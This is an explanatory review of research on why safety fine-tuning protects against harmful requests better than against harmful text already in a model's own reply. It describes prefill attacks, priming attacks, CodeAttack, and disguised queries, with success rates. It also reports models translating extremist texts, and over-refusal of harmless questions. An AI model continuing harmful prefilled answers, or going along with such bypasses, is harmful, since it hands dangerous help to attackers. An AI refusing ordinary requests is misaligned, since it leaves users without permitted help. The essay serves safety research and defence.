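# Why safety fine-tuning covers harmful user queries better than harmful model completions

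## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Safety fine-tuning is the part of a language model's training that teaches the model to avoid harmful answers. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text (pretraining), then train it further on dialogues so that it works as an assistant. They add the safety examples at this later stage. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) describes the aim as a model that obeys benign requests and refuses harmful ones.

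Since 2023, researchers and hobbyists have argued that safety fine-tuning covers harmful user requests far better than harmful text in the model's own partly written answer. On this view, a chat model that refuses to explain how to break into a house may well continue the explanation if its answer already contains the first three sentences.

### How a chat model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. In the notation of Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, $x$ is the input and $y$ the output, and a model with weights $\theta$ gives the output's token number $t$ the probability

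$$\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for everything in the answer before that token. So the answer's earlier tokens are input to its later ones, on the same footing as the user's words. In ordinary generation the model also cannot take anything back. If it turns to a refusal after a hundred tokens, the hundred tokens stay where they are.

This also holds for chat models. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who run open models, a chat is still a sequence of tokens, and chat training means training on sequences with a particular layout. The chat template creates that layout by adding fixed markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends.

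In one dialogue from the same guide, a user asks whether the moon or the sun is bigger, and the assistant answers "The sun." The template turns this dialogue into one string: a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the words "The sun.", and a closing marker. The question is the query. The answer, which the model produces one token at a time, is the completion. The assistant header is the set of template tokens just before the completion that mark the start of the model's turn.

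Hugging Face warns that without the header, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The header's form varies, even between two models fine-tuned from the same base. Zephyr has a dedicated marker for the assistant's turn, while Mistral's template only brackets the user's message, so the closing bracket is the last thing before the reply. Llama 2 works like Mistral. Llama 3.1 has a much more elaborate header. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) lists its parts as an end-of-turn token, two tokens enclosing the word "assistant", and a pair of line breaks.

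With something dangerous in place of the moon and the sun, the harmful text can be in the query $x$, before the header, or in the completion so far, $y_{<t}$, after it. Position within the completion matters too, so the literature measures depth, the number of completion tokens already written when someone tests the model's behaviour. Depth zero is the position right after the header, where an ordinary refusal begins.

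A harmful completion usually follows a harmful query. But the query can also look innocent or vague, with the harm appearing only as the completion develops. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) argues that the completion matters in practice because a model that must decide whether to refuse at the first token has only the query to go on, and the query may not contain enough information.

### What safety fine-tuning adds

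The usual recipe, as Qi and colleagues describe it, mixes two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply a query together with a good answer, and training raises the probability of each token of that answer given the query and the answer's earlier tokens. The quantity it minimises is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

averaged over the training examples. This is imitation, token by token.

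The other kind uses preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, a scoring model trained on human judgements rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the scoring model and trains directly on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other.

Refusal training is the part of safety fine-tuning that pairs harmful queries with refusals. The formula for imitation has a term for every position in the answer, so a developer could use it to train a refusal at token 200, after 199 tokens of harmful text. Whether the model learns to do that depends on whether the training data contains examples of it.

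### Prefilled text

A model that refuses at depth zero never reaches depth fifty of a harmful answer on its own. To find out what it would do there, a person or program has to write the first fifty tokens of the completion. Researchers call this prefilled text. The software leaves off the marker that would end the assistant's turn, so the model continues from the last word.

The technique began as a convenience for developers. Starting the completion with an opening brace gets an answer in JSON, a common data format, without an introduction. In an example from an older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour, and the developer starts the reply by choosing green and stops at "because". The model then has to give reasons for a choice it did not make. A safety test uses the same setup but starts the reply with harmful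 material.

Qi and colleagues ran the test by pairing harmful queries with harmful answers that another model had written. They fixed the first $k$ tokens of an answer, let the model under test write the rest, and varied $k$. Because the query stays the same, any change in the outcome must come from the completion. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test cases in which the model gives harmful help, with GPT-4 as the judge. Zhang and colleagues instead let the model write fifty more tokens and searched them for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". The two measures can disagree, because a completion can contain no refusal and still be useless to a wrongdoer. Arditi and colleagues therefore score refusal and harmfulness separately.

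This design doesn't isolate the effect of harmful completion text, for two reasons. First, the query in these tests is also harmful, so they measure what harmful completion text adds to a harmful query. Testing how a model treats harm in the completion alone requires a harmless query followed by a harmful partial answer. Second, any prefilled text, harmful or not, moves the model past the point where refusals normally start. A harmless opening of the same length, after the same harmful query, would show how much of the effect comes from position and how much from the harm.

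The model may also be able to tell that the words are not its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, point out that when a model refuses to continue a harmful transcript, it may be reacting to the harm or to signs of tampering, and you cannot tell which from the refusal alone. To study tampering without harm, they wrote 1,527 low-stakes either/or questions (independent games or blockbuster games, for instance) and kept those on which a model gave the same answer across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice. When they later asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether its earlier words were its own, it disowned 9–35% of these insertions, depending on their position, and never disowned unaltered text.

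The model also often drifted back to its usual preference without flagging anything, and across models this barely correlated with disowning the text (r = 0.08). Mismatched style mainly affected whether a model disowned the text, while mismatched preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual preference. In transcripts of seriously misaligned actions, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the inserted turns, but Wang and colleagues had no comparable transcripts written by the model itself, so they had no false positive rate to compare with that figure.

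This makes refusals after prefilled text harder to interpret than continuations. If a model stops because it spots the tampering, the test may overstate its safeguards against its own harmful text and make a gap look smaller than it is. There is no obvious reason why suspecting tampering would make a model more willing to finish a dangerous answer, though Claude Opus 4.5 did quite often go along with an inserted opening that it later disowned.

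The other limit is access, because outsiders cannot run the standard test on the newest Claude models through Anthropic's interface. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude models from the 4.6 generation onward return an error when a request ends with a prefilled assistant message, while earlier models still accept one. Outsiders can run the test on open-weight models, since whoever runs the model controls the whole string. Anthropic lists steering around unnecessary refusals among the former uses of prefilling, so developers had been relying on the effect for ordinary work.

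### An early version of the argument

People began making the argument informally after Meta released Llama 2, a family of open-weight chat models, in July 2023. Meta had trained the models for safety with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF, and context distillation, which trains a model to answer as though a safety instruction came before the query. People running Llama 2 on their own machines noticed that it would refuse a dangerous request in the normal format but answer the same request if the start of an answer was already written. Formatting errors tended to bring the refusal back. Academic work on the same weakness also dates from 2023; Wang and colleagues credit Vega and colleagues (2023) with introducing it under the name "priming attacks".

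The proposed explanation was that next-word prediction is much more deeply ingrained in models than anything safety training adds, so once an answer has begun, the tendency to complete the pattern outweighs changing course. The same tendency might explain why models struggle to correct themselves after making up a fact. According to this argument, safety training is misdirected because it teaches the model to sort prompts into safe and dangerous and to attach a stock warning to the dangerous ones, and people can disguise prompts in endless ways.

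This diagnosis suggested a remedy, which was to cut off the unsafe sample answers that developers already collect at random points and train the model to stop there, reconsider and decline. This should address prefilled text directly. It might also help against disguised requests, such as dangerous instructions presented as a poem, because the harm must eventually appear in the output. And it might weaken adversarial strings (odd-looking text that an attacker's algorithm adds to the end of a query), if their influence fades as the answer gets longer. The method was expected to need more training, because stopping halfway through a coherent answer goes against nearly everything a model learns in pretraining. A related idea was to replace refusals with answers too vague to be dangerous, so that an attacker's algorithm would have no obvious sign of success to optimize for.

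The claim was a conjecture, presented without an experiment. Its conclusion about the model's behavior is also based only on what is in the training data, which doesn't settle what the model does.

### Three claims that need separate tests

The claim of a data gap is that safety training sets contain many harmful queries followed by refusals but hardly any partial harmful answers followed by refusals. Counting both kinds of example in the training sets would test this. If refusals appear only at the start of completions, which *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* calls refusal position bias, that supports the claim. A substantial share of examples that begin a harmful answer and then refuse would be evidence against it. So would reinforcement learning in which the model often produced harmful openings and received low scores for continuing them. But counting examples doesn't show how the model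 behaves, since it might learn from harmful queries alone to avoid harmful text wherever it appears.

A behaviour gap means that a model resists the same harm less when it appears in the completion than when it appears in the query. Evidence for a gap would be a refusal rate that falls as depth increases with the query held fixed, while a flat rate would be evidence against one. If a harmless opening lowered the refusal rate as much as a harmful one, the gap would still be real, but it would depend on where a refusal can start and have little to do with the harm in the completion. One proposed cause is shallow alignment, Qi and colleagues' term for safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens.

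The strongest of the three claims is that there is a recognition gap, meaning that the model fails to register that its own text is harmful. Behaviour cannot settle this, because a model may carry information about harm internally and continue anyway. One can ask the model afterwards whether its answer was harmful, or examine its activations, the numbers it computes at each token on the way to a prediction. Arditi and colleagues averaged activations over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. They made several such candidates and kept the one that best switched refusal off when they removed it and on when they added it, so they call it a refusal direction. It tracks whether the model is about to refuse, whereas a harmfulness direction would track whether the text is harmful.

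Recognizing harm and refusing are easy to confuse in a model with refusal training, because it refuses most harmful instructions. A better test uses the model's activations while it is continuing a harmful completion. If a classifier can still use these activations to tell harmful text from harmless text, the claim of a recognition gap is doubtful. If the best available classifier does no better than chance, the claim gains some support, though a better classifier might still find the signal. Even a successful classifier does not show that the model uses the information when choosing the next token.

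The early argument about Llama 2 depends on the data gap, the behaviour gap and a causal link between them. It does not depend on the recognition gap, because its explanation is the model's tendency to continue an unfinished answer. The remedy depends on whether the model recognises the harm. If the model already recognises it, training or some outside mechanism has to connect that recognition to a refusal. Otherwise, the model would first have to learn what harm looks like in its own turn.

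## What models do with harmful text in the user's turn and in their own

It helps to know how large a behaviour gap is, and exactly which behaviours differ, before looking for its cause. Researchers have measured three ways harm can enter a dialogue.

| Case | The query | The completion when the test begins |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Asks for harmful help | Empty |
| Harmful material | Asks for a harmless task, such as a translation, and supplies a harmful text to do it on | Empty |
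| Harmful completion | In most tests, asks for harmful help | Already holds the start of a harmful answer |

The early argument about Llama 2 was that it treated harmful requests and harmful completions differently because of whose turn the text was in. But the difference could also arise because a request states what the user wants done and a partial answer doesn't. Harmful text that the user supplies as material, such as weapon instructions to translate, can separate these explanations because it is in the user's turn but isn't itself a request. If models refuse to translate the instructions as reliably as they refuse to write them, safety fine-tuning covers the user's turn. If they translate them, it covers only some of the text in that turn.

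Safety fine-tuning covers harmful queries well mainly when they look harmful. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused close to 100% of the requests in AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions, when the model's turn started empty. They also ran four programs that reword a query, or add text to it, until the model complies. On AdvBench requests, the average success rate across the four programs was 47% against Llama 2 7B, 76.5% against Gemma 2 9B and 98% against Ministral 8B.

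### Harmful text already in the completion

Zhang and colleagues wanted to test models that were already far into a harmful answer. This required long harmful answers, which well-trained models rarely write, so they fine-tuned a GPT model to write them. They collected its answers to requests from four public test sets: AdvBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. The answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens, long enough to cut off after 25 to 2,500 tokens. The researchers presented the fragments to nine open-weight models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the models' own unfinished replies, with the harmful requests still in the queries.

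With 25 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, roughly one sentence, refusal on AdvBench fell from about 100% to below 10%, even for recent models such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. With 500 tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused 0.4% of the AdvBench cases, 1.3% of the HEx-PHI cases and none from the other two sets. Claude Sonnet 4, which Zhang and colleagues treat as an example of safety training that reaches past the opening tokens, refused fewer than 25% of AdvBench cases at 100 tokens. Its refusal rate fell towards 0–15% across all four sets as the harmful text got longer.

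The drop comes before the completion contains much dangerous content. Zhang and colleagues describe the 100- to 200-token openings that got past Claude Sonnet 4 as generic or placeholder content, and a 25-token opening has even less room for useful detail. By then, the change is mostly that the model's answer has started to go along with the request. The AdvBench figure therefore doesn't measure how models respond to dangerous information in their own turn.

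Gemma 2 almost never refused after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, although a model that weighed the harm in its own text ought to refuse more often at that point than after one sentence. This isn't a clean test, because a longer answer also makes the model more likely to continue, which could offset any effect of the added harm. Whatever influence the accumulating harm had, it wasn't enough to bring refusals back. Zhang and colleagues could bring them back by inserting a new assistant header partway through the answer, which suggests that the ability to refuse was still there.

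All of these refusal rates come from a keyword search for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens. The search takes little compute and anyone can repeat it, but it can miss refusals and can also count harmful answers as refusals. The second error can occur when a model opens with an apology, follows it with "but" or "however", and then supplies the harmful content anyway, a pattern that Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*.

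For the depth measurements, the opposite error, missing a refusal, is more worrying because it would exaggerate the collapse. A model that resumes in the middle of a numbered list might switch to safety advice, or decline at token 60, without using a listed phrase inside the window. The search would record both as failures to refuse. Better methods exist, but they also make mistakes. Chu and colleagues compared automatic classifiers with human labels on 600 responses and found that Llama Guard 2 and 3, two of Meta's safety classifiers, agreed with the human labels about 80% of the time.

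Still, a scoring artefact probably doesn't explain a fall from nearly all to nearly none. The two Claude Sonnet 4 continuations that Zhang and colleagues print were both harmful, and neither trailed off; one ran to 941 tokens and the other to more than 4,096. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), a survey from the research organisation FAR.AI, graded how much harmful help each answer gave and found all 50 of the open-weight models it covered vulnerable to prefilled text.

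### Harmful material attached to a harmless task

Suppose a user pastes in an extremist pamphlet and asks for a French translation. Translation is harmless in itself, and the user hasn't asked the model to invent anything harmful. Chu and colleagues studied what models do in this situation.

The researchers first had an uncensored model answer harmful questions in ten categories, and kept the 1,357 answers that OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text, flagged as violations. The answers averaged about 311 tokens, and two people who checked a random 400 agreed that all were harmful. The researchers then attached each text to nine harmless tasks. Translating, polishing and summarising depend almost entirely on the supplied text. Extending it, explaining it and turning it into a story also need some of the model's own knowledge. The remaining tasks, such as writing posts on the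 same topic about an invented ethnic group, mostly draw on what the model already knows.

That made 12,213 responses for each of nine models, and the Moderation API labelled those as well.

| Model | Responses labelled harmful, averaged over nine tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 43.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 21.7% |
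| Gemma 7B | 11.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.3% |

Newer models did no better than older ones. GPT-5.2 produced harmful responses more often than GPT-4 Turbo, and the two most resistant models were small Llama models from 2023 and 2024. The rate of harmful responses varied widely by task, averaging 51% across the models for translation, 40% for summarising and 7% for topic writing. Qwen3 gave a harmful response to 96% of the translation requests. The category of the text also mattered. Texts depicting graphic violence drew harmful responses on an average of 4.8 of the nine tasks, compared with 0.9 for hateful texts.

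A faithful translation of a harmful text is itself harmful, and the same classifier that selected the inputs also judged the outputs. For translation, the rate of harmful responses is therefore close to the rate at which the model translated the text as asked. For topic writing, a low rate may only mean that the model wrote something new and bland without refusing.

It also isn't obvious that models should refuse to translate harmful text. Chu and colleagues appeal to a professional code that, as they describe it, requires translators to turn down material that could harm the public interest. But content moderators, courts and historians need translations of vile documents. The person asking also already has the text, although a translation can make it available to readers who couldn't use the original. These figures show how readily models comply when the harm is in the material they are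 given, but not how often they should have refused.

The position of harmful text within the user's turn also affected how often models responded harmfully. Chu and colleagues shortened 94 hateful texts to about 100 tokens and placed each one among four harmless passages of similar length. People labelled the translations by hand. Llama 3, the most resistant model in the main experiment, gave a harmful response 80% of the time when the hateful passage came third of five. Llama 2 peaked at 51%, when the passage came fourth. Harmful responses were comparatively rare when the passage came last, and Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo had their lowest rates in that position. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, gave fewer harmful responses when the passage was in the middle, but only because they tended to skip it.

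The amount of harmful text also mattered. In translations of texts about 1,000 tokens long, raising the harmful share from 10% to 100% lowered the rate of harmful responses by 29 to 49 percentage points for Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated nearly everything regardless. The first four models were therefore more cautious when the user's turn contained more harm, a pattern the depth measurements did not show for completions. Because the studies used different models and scoring, only the direction of these results can be compared, not their size.

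Chu and colleagues also told the models to check the material for safety before translating it. The rate of harmful responses fell below 5% for Gemma, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, and from 100% to 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models acted consistently with their own safety verdicts in more than 93% of cases. They could evidently recognize the passages as hateful, but mostly hadn't acted on this until told to check. This experiment again used only hateful texts, the category that models handled best in the main experiment, so the effect may be weaker for graphic violence.

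### Is the divide between request and content?

These results are evidence against the claim that safety fine-tuning covers the user's turn. Gemini 3 Pro gave a harmful response to 61% of the translation requests, even though the harmful text was entirely inside the user's message. That rate should be far lower if training had taught the model to screen everything the user sends. Training more likely teaches models to screen the requests themselves, so a harmful passage supplied as material to work on gets less scrutiny. The model's own half-written answer may get less scrutiny for the same reason, since it is also content rather than a request.

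The safety-check result fits this reading well, because when the user asks the models to check the passage, its harmfulness becomes part of the request, and the models respond to that harmfulness.

A further experiment by Chu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They asked models to write posts about a fictional character, using either only the hateful text supplied or both that text and their own knowledge. Restricting the model to the supplied text raised the rate of harmful posts by 32 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo and 23 for Vicuna, with smaller rises for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma. Chu and colleagues infer that models filter their own knowledge more strictly than what the user supplies, which would be the opposite of a simple bias against harmful text from the user. The difference may also arise simply because a model with more material to draw on dilutes the hateful text.

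However, the distinction between requests and content can't fully explain the gap. In the depth tests, the harmful request stays unchanged in the query while the completion grows from nothing to 25 tokens. A model that only screened requests should refuse at both lengths, but refusal on AdvBench falls from nearly all prompts to under a tenth. So a harmful request reliably produces a refusal only when an answer is about to start.

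Llama 2 7B is a clearer example because it appears in both studies. In the harmless tasks, it was among the models least likely to give a harmful response, at 8.7%. Yet it is also one of the nine open-weight models whose refusals, according to Zhang and colleagues, collapse quickly with depth, even though the request in the depth test is openly harmful. This model, at least, resists harmful text in the user's turn more than harmful text in its own. The 8.7% overstates that resistance, however, because it averages over tasks that rarely produce harm in any model, and the position experiment got past Llama 2 about half the time.

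The evidence indicates that models react to harmful requests much more than to harmful content, even when both are in the user's turn, and that they react to harmful requests mainly at the start of an answer. Neither study directly tests whether harmful content gets less scrutiny in the completion than the same content would get in the query. A direct test would keep the task harmless and change only where the harmful passage appears. For example, a user could ask for the next page of a story, with the harmful paragraph placed either at the end of the user's draft or at the beginning of the model's continuation. If the model objected in one case and carried on in the other, the difference would have to come from whose turn contained the paragraph.

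### Harmful completions that nobody prefilled

One objection to the depth measurements is that, in ordinary use, nobody writes the model's first sentence for it. If models never start a harmful answer unless someone forces them to, their behaviour 25 tokens into one matters little outside the laboratory.

Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, provide some evidence on this from tests without prefilled text. Annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 short prompts covering four kinds of harm (sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm) at four levels of severity, from safe to high. The researchers sent each prompt to either GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters off. People rated the prompt and the response independently on the same scale. The tests resemble ordinary use only in that the model wrote its whole answer. The prompts don't come from real traffic, so the percentages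 don't estimate real-world frequencies.

The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3.2%. Most of the 36% were safe prompts that got safe answers (364 of 447 exchanges). Of the 854 prompts with some harm in them, 763 (89%) got a less severe response, 83 got an equally severe one and 8 got a more severe one. The study's results for harmful requests fit the usual picture, in which models mostly refuse or tone things down. Models did worst on sexual content. A quarter of the sexual prompts still got a response with some sexual harm in it, compared with 7% to 11% for the other categories.

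The 40 escalations bear most directly on the objection. Of these, 32 began with prompts that the annotators had rated safe in every category. About 8% of the safe prompts led to a response with some harm in it, and those responses made up 23% of all the harmful ones. In these exchanges, a safeguard that checked only the query would have had no harm to detect, because the harm first appeared in the model's completion.

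But the harm was mild. Of the 32 responses, 29 reached only the lowest harmful level and 3 reached medium. One of the medium cases started from a factual sentence about the thumbscrew, an early modern torture instrument. The model, either GPT-4 or GPT-5.1, agreed and explained how the device crushed fingers and broke bones. Few people would want a model to refuse that prompt. Every high-severity response in the data came from a prompt that was already harmful.

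A second test by Hu and colleagues, with six models and 600 public prompts, gives higher figures. Between 6% and 14% of safe prompts led to a harmful response, depending on the model. I would not put much weight on these figures because an AI grader supplied the labels.

The same grader's harm flags matched the human labels only 23% of the time on responses that people had also rated. Hu and colleagues add that some of the apparent escalations were faithful historical or educational answers.

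So the objection is partly right, because models do produce harmful text on their own. But in this data that text is only mildly harmful, and none of it resembles the long, detailed answers that Zhang and colleagues used. The ratings cover whole responses, so they can't show whether a model ever began a seriously harmful answer and then stopped.

Disguised queries are a more serious way for a model to end up partway through a harmful answer, the situation a prefilled test constructs. When one succeeds, the model writes the harmful opening itself. The success rates of 47% to 98% in the AdvBench experiments suggest that models often fail to stop once they have started. Unlike in a prefilled test, though, the disguised query remains in context and may keep influencing the model, so a failure to stop has more than one possible cause.

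### Who can still write the start of a completion

The objection also depends on access. With open-weight models prefilled text is an ordinary option, but for a closed model the provider decides.

Anthropic's older guide for developers described prefilling as a powerful technique and recommended it even for keeping Claude in character during role play. But the ban that began with the 4.6 generation still applies to the newest models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, which advises putting instructions in the system prompt instead. Anthropic's API reference page, *Create a Message*, still explains how to prefill an answer on the few remaining models that support it. The page lists Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.5 is due to retire on 22 January 2027.

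The restriction also applies when the models run on other companies' platforms. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for a toolkit for building AI agents, describes a workaround that adds a user message when a conversation ends on an assistant message. This prevents the error, but it also closes the assistant's turn, so Claude starts a new answer at depth zero instead of continuing the old one.

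One narrow exception remains. When a Claude model refuses partway through an answer, a developer can retry the request on a substitute model and attach the partial answer. According to Anthropic, the substitute will accept this text as the start of its own answer even if it normally rejects prefilled text. Developers can't write whatever opening they like, because the interface checks that the retry matches the original, but the substitute still has to continue an answer that another model refused to finish.

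The newest Claude models also restrict edits to earlier parts of a conversation, though not as a measure against harmful completions. If a developer changes earlier messages and then sends back the model's encrypted reasoning from later ones, the request fails unless the developer agrees to drop that reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the restriction is meant to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's reasoning without permission.

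Blocking prefilled text prevents callers from writing the start of the model's reply, but it doesn't change what the model would do after a harmful opening, so Anthropic still tests for that. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model was slightly more susceptible to prefilled text than Sonnet 4.6, although most other alignment measures had improved.

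## What safety fine-tuning data contain and leave out

The simplest explanation for refusals that collapse partway through an answer is that training shows models many harmful requests and no half-written harmful answers. For standard refusal training this is accurate, and the gap is visible in the loss. Each training example pairs a harmful query $x$ with a refusal $r$, and training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\sum_{t=1}^{|r|}\log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}),$$

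where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs. This is the ordinary imitation loss with a refusal as the answer to copy. Everything to the right of the bar is the context for the next token. If the refusal is "I cannot help with that", the model practises predicting "I" from the query alone, then "cannot" from the query plus "I", and so on. Every context consists of a harmful query followed either by nothing or by the beginning of a refusal. If $h$ is a harmful answer to the same query, the model never practises on $x$ followed by the opening of $h$.

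Suppose a developer has 3,000 pairs, each consisting of a harmful query and a 100-token refusal. The loss then has 300,000 terms, one for each refusal token. The completion so far is empty in 3,000 of these terms and contains part of a refusal in the other 297,000, so it is never harmful. Doubling the set would add 3,000 harmful queries but no harmful completions.

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* describes an experiment with 3,000 harmful instructions from BeaverTails, a public collection, and 60,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Each ordinary example also trains the model to continue an answer it has begun. The data therefore contain 20 examples of continuing for every harmful instruction, and presumably few or none of stopping halfway.

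What the model learns in these contexts can still spread to others, because the same weights make every prediction.

### Refusals that come only at the start

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* presents evidence of refusal position bias by reporting where words such as "Sorry" and "I cannot" appeared in models' answers to 800 queries built using six attack methods. Llama 3 8B refused within its first five tokens 478 times, and Llama 3 70B did so 441 times. Each model refused later in its answer only twice.

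The smaller model got past its fifth token without refusing in 322 answers and refused later in 2 of them (0.6%). For the larger model, it was 2 of 359 (also 0.6%). The models wrote the openings of these answers themselves, with no prefilled text. Some of the answers may have been harmless or useless, in which case the models had no need to refuse later.

These counts come from the finished models' answers, so any conclusion about Meta's training data is an inference. The same paper's own training runs, which started from a Llama 3 70B without instruction tuning, provide a better-controlled comparison. After standard safety training on ordinary refusals, about 80% of the refusal words in the model's safe answers came at the start. Ordinary pairs therefore do produce a strong bias towards the start, though a less extreme one than the counts from Meta's chat models suggest. The 20% that came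 later don't necessarily mean that the model broke off something harmful, since a safe answer can open with a warning and then decline.

According to the paper, the bias has two consequences. First, the model lacks information when it decides whether to refuse from the query alone. Second, it doesn't learn to refuse later in a response, because it may come to rely on positional features, so it tends to continue unsafe text once it has started writing it.

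An attack called CodeAttack illustrates how a model can have too little information at the start to recognize a harmful request. The attack presents the task as code to complete, and the harmful request emerges only as the model fills in the code. Meta's Llama 3 70B chat model gave harmful answers to 80.5% of these queries, compared with 3% for a widely shared jailbreak prompt. Some of the difference could be because code looks unlike the dialogues in safety training. Having too little information at the start does more damage because the model also lacks the ability to stop once the harm becomes clear.

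### How one safety set came about

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) built the safety dataset in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* because they couldn't find an open one. They randomly chose 2,000 questions from a collection of people's attempts to provoke a model into harmful replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote safe answers, most of them refusals, and the researchers checked these by hand. They also used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn the questions into instructions, so a question about how to break into a house became a request for a step-by-step guide.

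The original collection included a model's replies, and people had scored the conversations for harm. Bianchi and colleagues replaced those replies because they were too generic and contained no reasonable refusals. Discarding harmful replies makes sense for imitation anyway, since a model that copies them learns to write them. But harmful completions in the raw material can therefore be lost when developers turn it into training data.

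The researchers added between 100 and 2,000 of the safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. Adding a few hundred, or about 3%, was enough to make LLaMA 7B substantially safer. With too many, the models began refusing harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds, because they resembled harmful ones.

A few hundred examples can't cover every harmful request, yet the models refused requests they had never seen. If refusals generalise so readily to new queries, a lack of examples alone doesn't explain why they fail to generalise to new positions.

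Part of the reason may be that refusals are so uniform. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) analyzed the dataset from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* and found that most of its refusals open with a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot", followed by reasons. They rewrote 256 of the answers in several forms, then fine-tuned base models (which have had only pretraining) on each version together with 1,024 ordinary examples. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. MaliciousInstruct, like AdvBench, contains harmful requests, while XSTest and OKTest supplied harmless requests that look harmful.

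| Form of the refusals in training | Complied, AdvBench | Complied, MaliciousInstruct | Complied, XSTest | Complied, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement first, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Statement in the middle of the reasons | 3% | 3% | 58% | 52% |
| Statement after the reasons | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Statement alone | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reasons alone | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |

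All five versions taught the model to refuse nearly all harmful requests, but the usual form, with the statement first, produced the most mistaken refusals. The wording of the statement explains only part of this. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!", a phrase unrelated to safety, before the reasons, compliance with the harmless XSTest questions fell from 71% to 44%. Replacing the stock statement with 15 different wordings raised compliance from 39% to 55%.

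In another experiment they added the statement only where the query contained a particular word, which affected about 51 of the 256 answers. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless questions containing that word dropped from 88% to 72%. Models trained with the statement paired with a different word stayed at 88% or higher on the same questions.

A fixed opening therefore seems to help models link refusal to superficial features of the query. Models trained on the usual form were also more certain about their first token, both for harmful requests and for harmless lookalikes. This would help explain why refusal training generalizes to new queries with similar wording but not to later positions in an answer. The tests don't establish this explanation, however, because they varied the query and not the completion. Even when the refusal statement came last, it followed harmless reasons,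 so the training data still had no refusals after harmful text in the completion.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) finds a related pattern in the gradients, the changes to the weights that training examples produce. The gradients for 200 harmful prompts with refusals lay mostly along a few directions. The researchers then attached the same refusals to harmless prompts and found that the shared refusals contribute to this concentration. Some of it remained after they controlled for the refusals, so the harmful prompts contribute too. A large set of refusals may therefore push the model in fewer distinct ways than the number of examples suggests.

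### Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning the model writes the answers itself, so harmful partial completions could turn up without anyone putting them in the data. Qi and colleagues argue that they hardly ever do. In its simplest form, the gradient that reinforcement learning follows is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right],$$

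where $R(x,y)$ is the score of the answer. The average runs over answers that the model itself produces, so a context influences training only as often as the model reaches it. A model that has learned to refuse at once seldom reaches a harmful opening, and therefore seldom receives a penalty for continuing one.

Suppose a model refuses immediately with probability 0.999 and developers sample 10,000 answers to harmful queries. On average, only 10 of the answers will not be immediate refusals, and some of those 10 will be harmless anyway. If the samples cover 3,000 different queries, the training data contain only immediate refusals for more than 99% of the queries.

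This illustration fits some models better than others. When Qi and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and GPT-4 judged none of the answers harmful. A Gemma 7B chat model began with "I am unable" in 96.7% of cases, but 2.1% of its answers were harmful. At that rate, 10,000 samples would contain 210 harmful answers. Developers usually make such samples rarer by first training the model to imitate refusals, so that it already refuses most harmful requests when reinforcement learning begins.

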